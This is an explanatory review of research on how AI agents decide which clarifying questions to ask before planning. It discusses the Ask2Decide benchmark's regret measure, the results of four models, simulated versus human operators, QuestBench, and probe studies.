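An agent that follows the value-of-information rule should ignore any fact that leaves its best action unchanged, however important the fact sounds. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a sweet factory choosing a blend of ingredients when its records hold the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. The glucose price isn't worth asking about, because the best blend is the same at the recorded price and the true one. Someone who knew everything except the true glucose price would expect that blend to earn $3,250, but it would earn $2,800 whether or not they asked. The maltose price is worth asking about because it does change the blend.

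The example comes from Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that Tang and colleagues built to test whether agents ask about facts like the maltose price and skip facts like the glucose price.

### Relevant facts and their twins

In each task, the agent makes a plan such as a delivery route or a nurse roster. It gets a short request, a set of records and a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for a precisely stated problem. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows four to eight facts that the records leave out or get wrong. A truck may have broken down this morning, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed. Before it submits a plan, the agent can question the operator, who may send up to 15 messages. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

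The main score is the first plan's loss, which is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan. The best plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1.

Tang and colleagues also use a solver to measure how much each hidden fact h matters. They call this its regret:

Δ_h = min_x max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

An agent that doesn't know whether h is true still has to commit to one plan x. The regret is the loss of the safest plan in whichever case is worse for it, h true or h false. The regret is zero if the same plan is best in both cases.

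Many of the relevant facts have a *twin*, a zero-regret fact of the same form about another object. An agent that asks about everything that sounds important will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, but one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more relevant facts than twins.

In one task, two vehicles give passengers door-to-door rides, and the agent has to minimise the total distance. Three of the hidden facts are:

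| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (twin) | 0 | 0 |

If the agent knows only the records, meeting vehicle 1's deadline makes the shortest plan 35.3 per cent longer. Once the agent knows the other facts, the deadline adds only 0.7 per cent, presumably because those facts already call for a plan that nearly meets it. The shortest plan based on the records already respects the ride limit, so learning the limit alone changes nothing. Once the agent knows the other facts, however, the limit makes the shortest plan 14.1 per cent longer. An agent that ranked its questions once at the start would therefore put the ride limit last. To avoid this, it has to rank them again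 after each answer, or look several questions ahead as in the example with two date formats.

Regret differs from the value of information because it ignores how likely the fact is to be true. Let p be the probability, given only the records, that vehicle 1 has the early deadline. A plan that ignores the deadline loses p on average. A plan that respects it loses 0.353 × (1 − p), because the detour may have been unnecessary. A reliable answer is worth the smaller of these two losses, which is 0.18 at p = 50 per cent but only 0.01 at p = 1 per cent. A fact with a lower regret of 0.141 but a 20 per cent chance of being true is worth 0.11, so it can be the better one to ask about.

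A fact with zero regret has zero value of information, whatever its probability, so the twins are useful controls even for an agent that maximises expected utility.

However, the twins are not perfect controls. The regret of vehicle 2's deadline is calculated by comparing the time in the records with the true time of 10:40. But the agent doesn't know the true time before it asks, and an answer of 9:30 might have changed the plan. The question can therefore have a positive value of information even though the answer turned out not to matter. For some tasks, Tang and colleagues considered more than two possible values, which reduces the problem. But even an ideal agent would probably ask about some twins, and nobody has measured how many.

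### What the four models asked

Four models attempted each task once with a simulated operator, and once with all the hidden facts supplied at the start:

| Model | Questions per task | First-plan loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts supplied | First plans that nobody could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 79% |
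| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 98% |

Most of the loss came from missing information, since the same models planned fairly well when they had it. The losses were high partly because a single missing fact can make a plan impossible. Each task has about three relevant facts, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52 per cent of them before its first plan. If it learned each fact independently at that rate, it would learn all three only 14 per cent of the time. It did somewhat better, producing the best possible plan on 28 per cent of tasks.

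Tang and colleagues counted what the models asked about before submitting a first plan. The figures for the 17 tasks in the "frontier-A" group, which are larger and involve many named objects, are separate:

| Model | Relevant facts, all tasks | Twins, all tasks | Relevant facts, frontier-A | Twins, frontier-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 28% | 32% |
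| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked about almost nothing. The other three models asked about relevant facts more often than twins, by 5 to 12 percentage points overall, but showed no clear preference on frontier-A. Subtracting the frontier-A results leaves 26 tasks, on which GPT-6.1 Sol asked about roughly 49 per cent of the relevant facts and 31 per cent of the twins, so it seems to favour relevant facts when the problem is small. These differences are uncertain because each model had only one run per task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the plausible range for facts learned is 42 to 63 per cent for relevant facts and 30 to 53 per cent for twins.

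GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on the large tasks but still missed most of the relevant facts. It asked 11.2 questions per task on frontier-A, compared with 3.3 on the easiest tasks, and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts (including those the operator volunteered) and 39 per cent of the twins.

The number of questions was limited, but asking carried no penalty, so asking about a twin is a mistake only if it uses up a question the agent needed for something else. On the small tasks, the more revealing error is therefore that the models stopped asking while relevant facts were still missing. On the easiest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans lost 0.18 on average after those 3.3 questions, but its loss was zero when it had all the facts. The limit matters more on frontier-A, where the agent can't ask about every object.

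The operator's rules also affect the results. Operators answer only questions about specific objects, so they don't answer "Has anything changed today?", though that might be the best opening question for a real dispatcher. Tang and colleagues rule it out because an agent could otherwise collect all the facts without thinking about its plan. The rule lets them measure how well an agent chooses its questions, but it probably makes the agents look worse than they would with a talkative person.

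### What people say when a plan is wrong

Suppose one agent asks when vehicle 1 has to be back. Another submits an impossible plan without asking, and the operator replies, "No, vehicle 1 has to be back by ten." Both agents can now produce the same final plan, so a score based on that plan would not distinguish them. The second agent depends on the operator to volunteer the missing fact, and language models playing users volunteer such facts much more readily than people do.

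Tang and colleagues measured the difference by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The participants saw the hidden facts and a check of each plan, and answered an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for a language model with a simple prompt.

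They then built a simulated operator called CalOp. It picks each type of reaction at the rate seen in the human sessions, and then a language model selects the facts and writes the reply. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48 per cent of the time. Averaged over 11 measures of how operators reply, it differed from people about half as much as the simple version did. The results in the tables above come from CalOp.

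The more realistic operator, CalOp, changed the conversations more than the plans. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks, the final plan was the best possible on 17 tasks with the simple operator and 20 with CalOp, but the average final loss was slightly higher with CalOp (0.167 against 0.136) because one more plan was impossible to carry out. A single run with one model can't show how much helpful simulators distort such tests in general. Scoring the first plan avoids much of the problem. This matters for models like GLM-5.3 Flash, whose loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections although it had asked almost nothing.

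Because people took part only as operators, and not as the planners who ask the questions, we can't tell whether a preference of 5 to 12 points is poor by human standards. Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, so the numbers may change.

### Choosing the right question from a list

An agent in Ask2Decide has to come up with its own questions. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) instead lists the possible questions and has the model choose one. Each incomplete problem lacks one necessary fact. For example, if a problem says that Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model should ask how many she had at the start, not how many she ate.

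Models from 2024 and early 2025 did well on school mathematics, where the best chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. They did much worse on logic puzzles, where the best score was 49.9 per cent (o1-preview), and on planning how to stack blocks, where the best was 47.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking).

In some of QuestBench's block-stacking problems, the model doesn't know the full starting position, but the shortest plan is the same in every position that remains possible. The right choice is then "No questions needed", as the value-of-information rule predicts. QuestBench otherwise treats the missing fact as necessary, so it can't show whether a model prefers a fact that matters a lot to one that matters a little. Ask2Decide adds that distinction and also scores the plan that follows.

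The low scores on logic and planning can't be explained by a failure to think of the right question, since it was on the list. Ordinary search software found that question in 99.8 per cent of the logic puzzles and 93.9 per cent of the planning problems when allowed to search ten steps deep.

### Why the questions miss

An agent could ask poor questions because it doesn't notice that information is missing. This was a serious problem in QuestBench's planning tasks. Three leading models were allowed to answer "not sure", which was the right answer in 41.8 per cent of cases, but when answering directly they chose it in at most 4.6 per cent.

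Newer models seem better at noticing that facts are missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extended the logic puzzles to problems with up to four missing facts and tested models including GPT-5. The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6 per cent of incomplete problems. But they underestimated the number of missing facts. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. An agent that thinks it needs one fact when it needs three will stop asking too soon, as GPT-6.1 Sol may have done on the easy planning tasks.

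Models found it harder to work out which facts were missing. When they could choose up to four facts to ask about, none picked exactly the right pair more than 40 per cent of the time, or exactly the right three more than 20 per cent. Telling them how many to choose helped only a little. The same models solved the puzzles when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty was in tracing the answer back to the facts it depended on.

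Li and colleagues had already suggested this, but on weaker evidence. When they kept only the problems for which a model could solve at least one complete version, its accuracy at choosing questions on the logic puzzles hardly changed. However, these puzzles have true-or-false answers, so a model can pass the filter by guessing. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, passed on 1,101 of 1,150 puzzles.

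Models can recover from a poor first question. Huang and colleagues found that models whose first question missed but whose second hit a relevant fact got enough information almost as often as those that started well. Models that asked for longer also tended to do better when more facts were missing. For these puzzles, at least, stopping too early may do more harm than asking one poor question. Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern in LHAW, where their language-model judge more often flagged questions the agent should have asked in attempts that failed.

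The task may also be easier when agents can pick the right question from a list. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), which tests whether agents recover hidden requirements before they build a planning model, reports that a system for tracking gaps in the problem helped most in a multiple-choice setting. In free-form conversation, the system had no consistent advantage over strong alternatives, and agents still made some assumptions without mentioning them.

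Some agents ask and then make poor use of the answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's internal activations whether a conversation still lacked necessary information. When the probe detected a gap, software made the model ask a question. The probe was right 74 to 88 per cent of the time when it triggered a question, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for random timing. Yet the models did not reliably complete more tasks with the probe than without it. Even perfect detection of missing information raised success by at most 0.08 over the probe. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem lies in how models use the answer. The models they tested had 8 to 12 billion parameters. Poor use of answers seems a less likely explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol's results, since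 it planned well when it had every fact from the start.

A model might also contain the information it needs without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to rank three models' possible actions by value in two tasks, finding a route through a small grid and choosing products in the simulated shop WebShop. In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, and the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. The corresponding figures for WebShop were about 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent. Adjusting the activations to favour the action that the probe ranked higher improved results for all three models. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop reward rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

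These results don't establish that agents represent which questions are worth asking. The agents' actions were moves and clicks, and they had no user to question. A probe trained on the right answers may also compute part of the value itself, by combining information that the model never combines. And the value of a question is harder to represent than the value of a move, because it depends on what the agent would do after each possible answer.

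For planning tasks, the agent could use its solver to make that comparison. In the dial-a-ride task, it could change vehicle 1's deadline from 11:40 to 10:00, solve the problem again and find that the old plan no longer works. Moving vehicle 2's deadline to 10:40 would not change the plan. The agent could weight the results by how likely each change is and ask about the entry with the highest expected loss. Tang and colleagues propose using the solver to rank questions but haven't tried it. The agent would still have to think of the possible changes, including rules that appear nowhere in the records, such as the 25-minute limit. On the largest tasks, where a single run of the solver can take minutes, it would also have to choose which entries to test.
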